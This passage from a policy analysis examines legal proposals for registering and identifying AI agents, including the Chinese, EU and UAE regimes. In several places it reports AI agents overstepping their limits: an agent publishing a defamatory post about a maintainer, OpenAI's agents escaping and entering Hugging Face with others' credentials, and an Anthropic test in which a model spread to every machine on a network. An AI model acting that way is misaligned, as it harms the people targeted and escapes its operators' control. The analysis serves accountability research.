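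Outsiders had little trouble recognising the agent as an AI. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated. He also noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which pointed to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program whose mascot is a lobster. A duty to disclose that the agent was an AI would have told Shambaugh almost nothing new, and he would still have needed to know who could stop it.

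The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. According to Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. They did not explain why they left it running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. Because the operator gave no name, outsiders have no good way to check any of this.

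If an ID requirement had been in force, GitHub or another intermediary could have held the operator's name and passed on a complaint on the first day. The operator might still not have stopped the agent, since they may have known about the post for some or all of those six days. But they would have known that Shambaugh could find them, and he could have considered legal action against them. An authority record might also have shown whether the operator had allowed the agent to write about people. A record written and signed only by the operator would prove less, because they could have changed it afterwards.

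The operator might well have complied with an ID duty. Someone who comes forward and apologises seems more careless than malicious, and careless people may follow a simple rule if they know about it. The duty would do much less about someone who built an agent specifically to harass people.

### Enforcement against agents at home

When a company runs an agent, the authorities can fine the company or order it to stop. A private person who wants to avoid identification can remove these means of control one by one.

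The first is the company that supplies the model. MJ Rathbun used models from several providers, and a law could have required each to verify its customers. Splitting the work among them made it harder for any one provider to notice a problem, but investigators could still have asked each one who had paid. If the operator had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, there would have been no provider to ask. Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall a model's files once they have left the developer's control.

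Hugging Face's experience shows why people want open-weight models and why they are hard to police. When it tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also meant that no sensitive data left the company. An operator who wants to hide an agent benefits from the same privacy. GLM-5.2 was good enough to help reconstruct a complicated break-in, although open-weight models may trail the best closed ones.

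The agent software is a second possible point of control. OpenClaw runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging services, as Willison explains. Earlier agent software required users to write code, but OpenClaw let anyone who could type a WhatsApp message use an agent, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. A legislature could require such programs to attach an ID by default. Most users would probably leave the setting alone, so this would be an easy way to reach careless operators. But anyone can edit open-source software, so a determined operator could remove the ID and share the altered version.

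The machine an agent runs on can also make it hard to trace. An agent on a home computer has no hosting company, and its traffic may look to a website like any other household's. The police may be able to trace it through the internet provider, but they will rarely do so over a nasty blog post. If the operator rents a server abroad, investigators may need help from another country, which may not have a similar law. Kwon appeared before a committee in Sydney and admitted that OpenAI's response had not been good enough, but a hobbyist on another continent has much less reason to appear.

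That leaves the sites the agent visits, such as GitHub, as the only companies that could refuse it service. A ban on running unidentified agents would still give prosecutors a simpler charge once they had found an operator, because they would need to prove only that the agent had no ID, not that its owner had intended to defame anyone. But for self-hosted agents, the main difficulty is finding the operator, and a criminal penalty does not make that easier.

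### What hobbyists would have to do

A student might run OpenClaw on an old laptop to correct spelling mistakes in the documentation of open-source projects. A ban that covered her would require her to prove her identity to an approved issuer and obtain a credential. If the law also required an authority record, she would have to specify what the agent may change and for how long. A logging duty would require her to keep records of its work. She might create a dozen agents in a weekend and delete most of them before it ends. A large company can automate the compliance work and spread the cost over millions of customers. The student may give up, or carry on and break the law without knowing it.

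A volunteer who publishes a small program for running agents can't control whether a stranger uses it without an ID. If the law made the volunteer responsible, the safest course would be to stop publishing. Limiting the duty to the person who runs the agent would avoid this, but the law would then not cover the default setting in OpenClaw unless it treated widely used programs differently. Biometric Update raises a similar concern that broad requirements before release could burden smaller developers and delay legitimate security research.

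The lack of IDs also harms open-source developers, including Shambaugh. His work on matplotlib includes sorting incoming code proposals, which Willison describes as a thankless task. An agent can produce such proposals much faster than a person can review them, and with no operator to contact, the maintainer cannot ask anyone to slow it down. The student's dozen agents may be harmless individually, but maintainers who receive contributions from thousands of students like her might welcome a rule that let them tell the contributors apart. Open-source developers as a group would therefore not necessarily oppose an ID duty.

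### Duties on hosts, penalties after harm and exemptions

The law could spare hobbyists by putting the duty on hosting companies, which rent out the computers that many agents run on. A host usually knows who pays the bill. The law could require it to verify that person's identity and to act on serious complaints, perhaps by shutting the machine down. The host would not have to work out which customers run agents, which would be difficult because a server running an agent can look much like one running a shop's website. This duty would have given Shambaugh another company to complain to if MJ Rathbun's virtual machine was on a rented server and he could find out who the host was, but it would not have helped if the machine was on a home computer.

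Hosts' records can also identify the wrong person. In the Hugging Face attack, the host could have named the Modal customer whose program an agent had taken over, but that customer was a victim. Hosts would therefore need time to investigate before cutting anyone off, and a law that automatically held the account holder responsible would be unfair. Verification would also burden ordinary customers who have never run an agent.

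The law could also leave hobbyists alone until their agents cause harm. Australia is considering a criminal offence, aimed at companies, of failing to prevent an AI system's misconduct. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded", as quoted in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A version for individuals could apply to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who claims not to have read the post, and could carry a higher penalty if the agent had no ID. The student would then face no penalty as long as her agents harmed nobody, and would have a reason to identify any that might.

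This approach depends on someone opening a case. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusions. But HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. If a breach of a government's own website leads to no investigation, a volunteer with a complaint about an unknown person's agent has little reason to expect one.

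Harsh penalties might also discourage operators from coming forward. Everything known about MJ Rathbun's operator comes from a voluntary statement, which they might not have made if they had faced prosecution. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report incidents promptly. It would make sense to offer private individuals the same protection if they give their names, at least to the authorities.

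A third option is to exempt local use. The exemption would have to depend on where the agent acts, not where it runs, because an OpenClaw agent on a home laptop can still message strangers. A baker's agent could sort recipes on her computer without an ID but would need one before emailing the mill. The exemption would have stopped covering MJ Rathbun at its first contribution on GitHub.

OpenAI's agents in July would have qualified for such an exemption until they escaped. A legislature could end the exemption as soon as an agent reaches someone else's system, and require the operator to notify the people affected after learning of it. This would be much less work for a hobbyist than registering every agent in advance, but a hobbyist who leaves an agent running unattended for a week may well not notice when it reaches another system.

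## Proposals to make unregistered agents unlawful, and the alternatives

Calls to outlaw machines that pass as people are older than today's agents. In 2015 Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, proposed a "red flag" law, named after the 1865 British statute that required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Designers would have to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and the systems would have to identify themselves at the start of every interaction. In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the law should treat "counterfeit people" like counterfeit money and punish those who make them or pass them on. Both men mainly wanted people to know when they were dealing with a machine. Scott Shambaugh already knew that MJ Rathbun was a machine when it attacked him, but he did not know who ran it. More recent proposals would use registration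 to identify who runs an agent.

### From registered models to registered agents

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. Only developers of the most capable models would have to register. They would tell the government, in confidence, the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not have to hand over the model or, at first, meet any safety standard. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive answers could lose its registration.

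The unusual part is the ban on use, which would apply to companies, individuals and governments that buy a model's services. A bakery that paid for a chatbot built on an unregistered model would break the law along with the developer, so it would have a reason to ask for proof of registration before buying.

A register of models cannot show who sent a particular agent, since thousands of businesses may use the same model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, therefore proposes registering agents too. She borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Such an agent would sign supply contracts, set prices and perhaps hire people. If it sold a faulty toaster, the buyer would need someone to sue, most obviously the user who started the agent,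 but might have no way of finding that user.

Companies also posed the problem of finding someone to sue, and the law solved it with registration. A business has to file an address and name someone who will accept legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants agents to have similar identification that is public, durable and traceable. She leaves open who should pay for the harm agents cause. A legislature that made users or developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, would need a register to find them. It would also need one to record agents' assets if it one day let people sue agents directly, as they sue companies.

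### How the two-sided duty works

If the law bound only operators, the state would have to find unregistered agents itself. Hadfield would also place a duty on the other party to a transaction. She developed this proposal for models and suggests it for agents as well.

Suppose a country adopted it. The baker, or the software company that runs her agent, would enter the agent and the person responsible for it in a register. The law would require the mill to check the register before dealing with any agent. When the baker's agent placed an order, it would present its registration, and the sale would go ahead if the mill's software found a valid entry. If the mill sold to an unregistered agent without checking, it would risk a penalty.

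Hadfield compares this with the duties of employers and banks. An employer can face a penalty for failing to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, and a bank for failing to check that a business customer has registered with the state. Both are easy for the authorities to find and have something to lose. The comparison fits a bank that opens an account for an agent better than it fits the mill. The bank checks each customer once, when it opens the account, and can take its time. The mill's web shop receives orders from people and agents through the same page, and only the agents need to register, so unless the mill can tell them apart, it has to question every customer or guess which ones are agents.

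Where the check works, it gives operators a commercial reason to comply, because an unregistered agent that nobody may trade with is worth little. The baker would register hers, and a software company that wanted her business would make registration easy. The state could concentrate on checking the businesses that deal with agents.

The same mechanism reaches foreign developers, who can ignore a fine from another country's regulator but not the loss of every business customer in a large market. This pressure works only on agents used for trade, and the agent that copied files from Australia's Medicare portal was not buying anything. The 2023 Carnegie proposal covered individuals as well as businesses, whereas Hadfield now speaks of penalties for commercial buyers. The narrower duty would be easier to enforce and would spare individuals, but they could then deal with unregistered agents without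 penalty.

A regulator could also suspend an agent's registration if the agent had broken the law or its training did not meet a legal standard. Every later check would then fail, and the agent could no longer earn or spend money with businesses that obeyed the law. This would work only if counterparties kept checking, and Hadfield suggests that buyers might verify a model's registration each time their software calls it.

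The agent would keep running after a suspension. Suspension would have made no difference to MJ Rathbun, which sold nothing, unless the law treated GitHub as a counterparty. A suspension could also affect too many people. If the register listed agent products, suspending one because of a single bakery would stop the agents of thousands of other operators, and a technical fault at the register could do the same. A statute would have to specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and how quickly an operator can appeal.

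### Registration through a company run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for compulsory registration. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents come to her door because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, the rest deny responsibility, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

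Their remedy is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company that humans own and AIs run. A national register would record its owners and its agents' public keys. A public key lets anyone verify a signature made with the matching private key, so the mill could confirm in milliseconds that an order came from a registered A-corp. Besides identifying each agent, the register could record its authority, such as permission to commit the company to at most $10,000, in one market, until a fixed date. An order outside those limits would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the cardholder's limit.

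Arbel and colleagues say the technology already exists, and point to the certificates that browsers check billions of times a day. Those certificates show which website a browser has reached, but not what the website's owner has authorised the site to do, so the comparison supports the ID better than it supports the authority record.

They give four reasons why the market would not get enough agents registered. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to ask for its credentials. A deceptive agent can falsely claim to belong to an A-corp. A money launderer and his customer may both prefer secrecy. An ordinary business may prefer not to check, because checks cost money and turn customers away, and nobody can blame it for what it did not know. This last problem is the most likely one for the mill, and a duty to check would remove it.

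Arbel and colleagues would require agents that take economically significant actions to register and present credentials, and require businesses and platforms to verify them. A counterparty that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents might lose access to the financial system. Though strict, the proposal relies mostly on excluding unregistered agents from trade. The criminal penalties it suggests are for presenting fraudulent credentials. A baker who merely forgot to register her agent would be unable to buy supplies through it, but would not be prosecuted.

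They also describe a lighter version, limited to fields such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving. In their June summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, they call for mandatory registration only in high-stakes domains.

The summary also criticises a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would allow companies run entirely by AI agents if they declared this in their charters and included the word "Automatizada" in their names. Such a company would be liable with its assets for harm its agents caused. Arbel and colleagues approve of that rule but call the naming requirement "a label, not a leash". The bill would not create a register of keys or require companies to disclose their ultimate owners, so a victim might be unable to tell which company's agent had caused the harm.

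Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that agents should be registered when they are created. If an agent is registered later, there is no record of who authorised its earlier actions. Waiting also lets the number of unregistered agents grow, and the benefit of a register depends on the share of agents in it. A government could accredit an independent body instead of building the register itself. The protocols the paper recommends come from Nooriam, a company that stands to benefit if governments adopt them. The point about timing holds for any register, but it has to be weighed against the fact that the standards are not yet ready to carry an authority record.

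### Making identification worth the trouble

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues argue that even without a general law, the services agents want to use can make showing an ID worthwhile. A website could let agents with IDs skip the tests that separate people from machines. It could also reserve its plugins, the interfaces built for AI systems, for agents with IDs. Plugins were more reliable in 2024 than having an AI click through ordinary web pages, so access to them was an incentive, but it weakens as agents get better at using pages made for people. Large companies could also refuse to deal with unidentified agents, and users' own assistants could warn them about such agents.

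Chan and colleagues would have only a few services, such as banks, require agents to have an ID. Other services would still admit agents without one. If the rule were mistaken, it would only slow down the student with the spelling-correction agent, whereas a ban would force her to stop using it.

For people who run their own agents, they suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. The student could request an ID in moments, which would remove much of the burden on hobbyists. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the website, not her identity. If the service for agents worked the same way, a counterparty could verify an ID but could not trace it to a responsible person. To make the student traceable, someone would have to do the step that takes effort, which is checking her identity at least once.

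The law could also reward registration. Blycha and colleagues summarise a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three tiers of registration, modelled on corporate law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, and gives the deployer legal protections. Full registration adds a bond, which is money pledged in advance to meet claims, and a procedure for resolving disputes. Careful operators would have a reason to register even without the threat of a penalty. However, protecting them from claims could leave victims with less compensation, unless the bond was large enough to cover the harm.

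### One purchase traced through a voluntary design

On 8 and 9 August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry attended a workshop hosted by Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published the resulting design, which links each agent to a responsible person but keeps that person's name out of ordinary transactions.

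Suppose the baker wants to know where wheat prices are heading but would rather the mill did not find out she is asking. She tells her agent to buy market data online for up to €200 a month until the end of December.

She first registers the agent with a third-party registry, which records her as its principal. The registry issues pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. They are pseudonymous because, like licence plates, they mean little to a stranger, and pairwise because the agent uses a different one with each counterparty, so two data companies cannot compare records and discover that they share a customer.

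The agent also has a profile at the registry, which lists the agent's provider, underlying model and principal, as well as what the agent may do and who approved that. The profile may also describe the agent's purpose in general terms.

The agent first requests a free sample from a data company, which ignores the identifier because it has no reason to care who is asking. The agent then buys a €15 report, paying in advance, and the company checks only that the identifier exists. When the agent asks for €150 of data on credit, the company wants to know whether anyone has authorised the purchase. The agent permits a query to the registry, which confirms that the agent may buy market data up to that value without revealing the baker's name.

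A week later the agent malfunctions and sends so many requests that the company's website goes down for an afternoon. The company blocks the identifier and takes its evidence to court. A neutral third party holds the baker's details in escrow and releases them only through due legal process. The court orders disclosure, and the company learns whom to sue, which Shambaugh never did.

The €200 monthly limit, like the limit of one flight, is hard to enforce because each data company sees only its own sales. The registry could keep a running total, but it would then know what the baker spends and where, which is the kind of information the pairwise identifiers were meant to keep separate. Similarly, if the agent overloads three websites, each website's complaint will give a different identifier, and only the registry can tell that all three belong to the same agent.

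The system's main weakness is that it is optional. The baker can skip registration, and the data company can sell to her agent anyway. If the website then goes down, the company has no identifier to take to court. The system fails when both sides are careless, and careless operators are the group most likely to follow an identification rule if it were law.

### Whether Hadfield's proposals conflict

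Hadfield and colleagues say their design needs no new legislation or government body, but Hadfield's own article calls for laws that require registration. The table lists both proposals with the others.

| Proposal | Who must register | Must counterparties check? | Who can learn the principal's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Agents, under a public regime created by law | Yes, if registration is to work as an off-switch | The public |
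| Arbel and colleagues | Agents taking economically significant actions, or only those in high-risk fields | Yes | Investigators; possibly anyone who searches the register |
| Chan and colleagues | Nobody in general | Only in a few consequential services | Depends on the setting |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Nobody | No | The registry or escrow holder, and others after due legal process |

The proposals differ largely in timing. The workshop paper says the system could start with industry adopting existing standards, which does not rule out a later law. Hadfield's article acknowledges that people are exploring private regimes, but says these can manage only relations between their members and between the parties to a transaction. She argues that registration has to be public to protect outsiders. A data company can agree to a registry's terms before it sells anything, but a neighbour whose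 fence is knocked down by an agent-controlled drone has made no such agreement, and under a voluntary scheme the drone may have no identifier.

The two proposals also differ on secrecy. Hadfield's article calls for a public link between the agent and an accountable person, while the workshop would hide that person's identity until a court intervenes. As a compromise, a register modelled on the company register could publish an address where someone accepts legal papers for the agent, and keep the accountable person's name in escrow. A claimant could then start a case without knowing the name.

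The two proposals are harder to reconcile on whether counterparties must check the register. The off-switch works only if they do, and the workshop would make checking optional. A suspended agent could then keep trading with every business that didn't check. A legislature that wants the off-switch has to make checking compulsory, at least for the transactions it most wants to stop.

The proposals overlap most on high-risk transactions. The workshop paper proposes stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Arbel and colleagues would accept a ban on unregistered agents if it were limited to high-risk fields, and Chan and colleagues would let governments compel a few consequential services to ask agents for IDs. A duty to identify agents that applied only to banks, chip-rental companies and laboratories thus has support from people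 who disagree about a general ban. It would also avoid most of the difficulty an ordinary business would have in telling agents from human customers, because these businesses already have reasons to ask who their customers are.

### Surveillance and the loss of anonymity

A person who delegates much of her life to an agent leaves a trail wherever the agent shows an ID. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. Even without a name, the times and details of an agent's activity could identify its user. If a company keeps a database linking IDs to user accounts, attackers could steal it, or an overreaching government could demand it. Services might also rank users by their agents' records and turn some away unfairly.

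Arbel and colleagues reply that registration can work like a credit card. The shop learns that the card is valid, while the bank withholds the customer's name unless legal process compels disclosure. This protects the baker from the mill, but someone still holds a record of what she buys. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with other parts of their proposal. They write that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans and, in their summary, that changes in ownership must be on public record. If the mill can look up the owner of an A-corp, leaving the baker's name off the credential does little to hide it.

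The workshop's design protects privacy better, because counterparties cannot combine their records and the name stays in escrow. Blycha and colleagues would also keep names out of the register's visible entries. These protections depend on the courts and on the registry's security. In a country where judges approve every request from the police, escrow would not slow the police down much, and a single registry would let them search all the records in one place. Splitting the records among several registries would reduce that danger but slow investigations.

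People without agents could lose some privacy too, because a shop that must check every agent first has to work out which customers are agents. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to prove they are not agents, although Arbel and colleagues say their own system would place no new identification burden on humans acting for themselves. A general ban on unregistered agents would spread such tests across the web. A legislature could limit the harm by requiring checks only where customers already identify themselves, as they do at a bank.

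### Whether existing liability law is enough

One argument against a registration duty is that it adds paperwork to rules that would work without it. Every agent in the examples so far had a person or company behind it, and the law already binds people and companies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the common law holds a principal to what a human agent does within actual or apparent authority. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those caused by the system's continued learning after release. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes a defect.

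Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue more broadly against panic, saying that existing technical and legal controls can be enough if developers keep improving how well models follow human values. An agent usually works through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another, and the service behind it can limit what the agent may request. Such limits suit software better than the penalties that discipline human agents. They work when an agent uses the interface it is given, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials.

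A legislature could strengthen liability instead of requiring registration. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law as a guide to such a regime, without claiming that this law applies directly to AI. Those who design, deploy and supervise agents would be liable for foreseeable harm, and an agent built for a specialised field would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one.

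All of this works well when the victim knows whom to sue. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, a tribunal held the airline liable, and the passenger didn't need an agent ID to identify it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety. The courts have yet to decide whether existing law covers this, but California could name a defendant because OpenAI had disclosed its role.

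An unidentified operator escapes liability, however strict the rules are. Riedl and Desai (2025), who doubt the need for sweeping new rules, recognize part of this problem in *AI Agents and the Law*. They describe a "disclosure problem" in which someone who deals with an agent needs to know about its principal to decide whether to do business and to make sure liability falls on the right party. They propose that companies build disclosure into the design of shopping agents as a best practice, and do not call for a register.

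The objection is therefore strong against registering agents that already act under a known company's name, but weak against registering agents whose operators nobody can find. Those operators are also the least likely to register, so a ban has to do more than make failure to register an offence.

### Operators who never register

Hadfield and colleagues predicted in 2023 that most of those who complied would mean no harm. They thought this was useful because a developer that avoided such a simple duty would stand out and merit closer attention from the police.

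That reply is more convincing for models than for agents. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so officials might notice if one were missing from the register. They would not notice an unregistered agent among billions until it did something that drew attention, and an agent that passes for a human customer does not stand out.

The duty to check is a better answer, because it hinders criminals without anyone having to find them first. An unregistered agent would have trouble opening an account or renting a server from a business that obeyed the law. Blycha and colleagues apply this to agents that copy themselves. They cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials. Such an agent may have no principal who could register it. If businesses refused it, it could not buy computing power or sell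 its work, though Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that registration would not stop it from breaking into machines.

Criminals could also borrow an ID. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult using their own genuine ID to buy alcohol for a minor. Someone who lends an ID risks lasting damage to its reputation, but may accept that if paid enough. Other criminals would move to marketplaces that do not require ID. The duty would still raise the cost of fraud, which matters most for schemes that need thousands of agents and earn little from each. It would be less effective against a patient attacker who needs only one agent and one borrowed ID.

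### A false sense of safety

Registration could lead people to trust agents they should not. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent might pose as someone else's if counterparties cannot verify IDs reliably. Investigators who relied too heavily on the ID could then accuse an innocent user who lacked the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend that an ID never be the only evidence. A law that presumed the registered person responsible would conflict with this recommendation, so it would have to give that person a realistic way to rebut the presumption.

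The information behind a genuine ID may also be out of date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's safety. They suggest regular audits, which are feasible for a few large developers but hardly for every student who builds an agent.

Even accurate entries would mislead people who mistook registration for approval. Under the 2023 proposal a developer could register a model without passing any test, and Hadfield says the same of her model register. A regulator could add safety requirements later, but until then it should describe the register as a directory of responsible parties. Chan and colleagues observe that internet users sometimes ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy. If shops and banks treat a valid registration as the only check they need, criminals will have a stronger reason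 to obtain one, and a mill may stop checking whether an order for forty tonnes of flour makes sense.

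## Compulsory registration in China, the European Union and the UAE

China, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have each built or planned a compulsory register of AI systems. Whether an agent must be registered depends on where people use it or who runs it, not on how capable it is. As of December 2026, none of these registers makes it illegal for a private person to run an unidentified agent. The UAE's covers only agents that the federal government uses, and the EU's will not start in practice until December 2027. China's plans are the broadest, but most are not yet binding.

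### What the Chinese government has proposed

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. Most of the Opinions' 38 points promote the use of agents in fields from farming to the courts, but a few deal with what agents may decide and how regulators could keep track of them.

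The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and to have the final say over them. For the baker, signing a lease might be a decision for her alone, ordering flour might need her authorisation, and comparing prices might need nothing. The Opinions give no such examples and set no spending limits, so someone still has to decide which decisions belong in each category. Geopolitechs expects that what once looked like ordinary product design choices, such as whether an agent may make payments or delete files, will increasingly become regulatory questions.

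These categories would be a useful basis for an authority record, though the Opinions do not require one. The baker's agent would have to stay within what she authorised, but it would not have to prove to the mill that it had.

Registration rules depend on the sector. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to apply measures such as testing, recalls of faulty agents, and filing, which means submitting details of a product to the authorities. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer companies to assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of platforms and industry bodies. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but healthcare, transport, media and public security are likely candidates, because another point in the Opinions supports mandatory standards for them.

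The agencies also want to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, help agents find one another and record each agent's declared capabilities. The platforms would also hold information about the developer, deployment method, protocols and any compliance certificates. This list does not include the principal or the limits of the agent's authority. If the government built the platform as described, the mill could look up who developed the baker's agent but not whether she had allowed it to buy forty tonnes of flour.

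### What binds in China now

The Opinions have no commencement date and no fines. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the government's website, calls them "implementation guidelines". A legal commentary, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, calls them a policy document. The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents them as a way to carry out the "AI+" initiative, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The CAC's official said the agencies would next improve supporting policies.

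So an operator cannot breach the Opinions as it could a statute, but they may still influence companies. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Such organisations have good reason to follow guidance from agencies that also regulate them, while a hobbyist has much less.

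Interim measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026, after five agencies issued them in April. Some secondary accounts say that the Opinions became enforceable that day, apparently confusing the two policies. They are easy to confuse because two popular chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen, announced that they would withdraw their "agent" functions on 15 July, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026). In Chinese apps, the word for agent often refers to a chat character that a user has customised rather than software that can place orders. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, also groups the Opinions with the rules on human-like AI as developments of July 2026, although the Opinions were issued in May. On 1 July, a national standards committee also issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy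 agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*.

Chinese regulators can act against agents without any of these new documents. Sing Tao Headline reports that Shanghai's internet regulator removed more than 14,000 non-compliant agents in a campaign against abuses of AI apps. Many were probably chat characters, since the regulator was also pressing platforms to protect minors and prevent emotional dependence. A regulator can remove this many agents when a few large platforms host most of them, but it could not remove an agent from someone's laptop this way.

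### From a voluntary standard to a code in every phone

In June the State Administration for Market Regulation released China's first national standards for connecting agents to one another. The series, GB/Z 185-2026, has seven parts, two of which deal with identity. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, compares the codes described in the standards to identity cards.

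MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes a registration service that verifies each agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the agent's identity. Two agents must authenticate each other before they work together, and the result determines which tools and services they may use. This system is more complete than the Western standards a company would have to combine for the same purpose. MIIT's explanation covers permission to use tools but does not mention a record of what the person behind the agent has allowed.

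Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) reports that state television described the result as a unified identity framework for all AI agents. The letters GB/Z mark it as a guidance document, whereas China's mandatory national standards carry the letters GB alone. The Opinions likewise only encourage companies to follow the relevant standards, according to the Chinese text that the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English translation.

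MIIT has since begun to use the standards for devices that come with an agent already installed. On 6 November it published a notice covering phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices, according to 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. China tests telecoms devices before allowing them onto its networks, and Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* reports that these tests must now check that the agent and the device work together properly. The agents should also have a unique identity code, with reference to the national standards. Before upgrading an agent on phones already in use, a company must give MIIT a plan setting out the timing, the users affected and the security measures. Experts assess the plan before the upgrade goes ahead.

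For ordinary users, this is the closest any of the three governments has come to compulsory agent IDs. A new phone would come with an agent that already has a code, so the buyer would not need to register anything, and MIIT has to supervise a limited number of manufacturers and developers instead of millions of owners. But "with reference to" is weaker than an order to comply with the standards, and Yesky does not mention a duty to show the code to websites. The notice also does not cover the student who runs OpenClaw on an old laptop.

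Under the notice, app stores must also have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may operate their apps. Agents may not force access to an app whose developer has not agreed. A bank could therefore bar all agents on these devices from its app, but this alone would not help it tell a well-run agent from a dangerous one.

A stricter law may follow. In July the CAC consulted on revised rules for internet information services that would require providers to get approval from the telecoms authorities. Serious offenders could be blacklisted and lose the right to operate. Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) that internet information services now take the form of agents as well as apps. If the final rules follow her reading, offering an agent to the public without approval would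 be unlawful. The company providing the service would need the approval, not a baker who used an approved agent.

In its plan for 2026 to 2030, China also promises specific rules for agents and standards for their identifiers. The plan does not yet specify how to authenticate an agent or establish its authority to act for a user, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

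### The EU's register of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk AI systems, most of it public. It covers a list of uses that can seriously affect people's lives, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. Before a provider sells such a system or puts it into service, it must enter its own name and contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, and a short description of the data and logic the system uses. The entry also shows whether the system is still on the market and in which countries. Systems for policing and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, and systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally.

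Public authorities must also register their own use of a high-risk system, and must not use it if they find that the provider has not registered it. This ban resembles Hadfield's proposal that counterparties should check a register before dealing with an agent, but it applies only to public bodies that want to use a system themselves. A private employer does not have to register its use of a recruitment agent.

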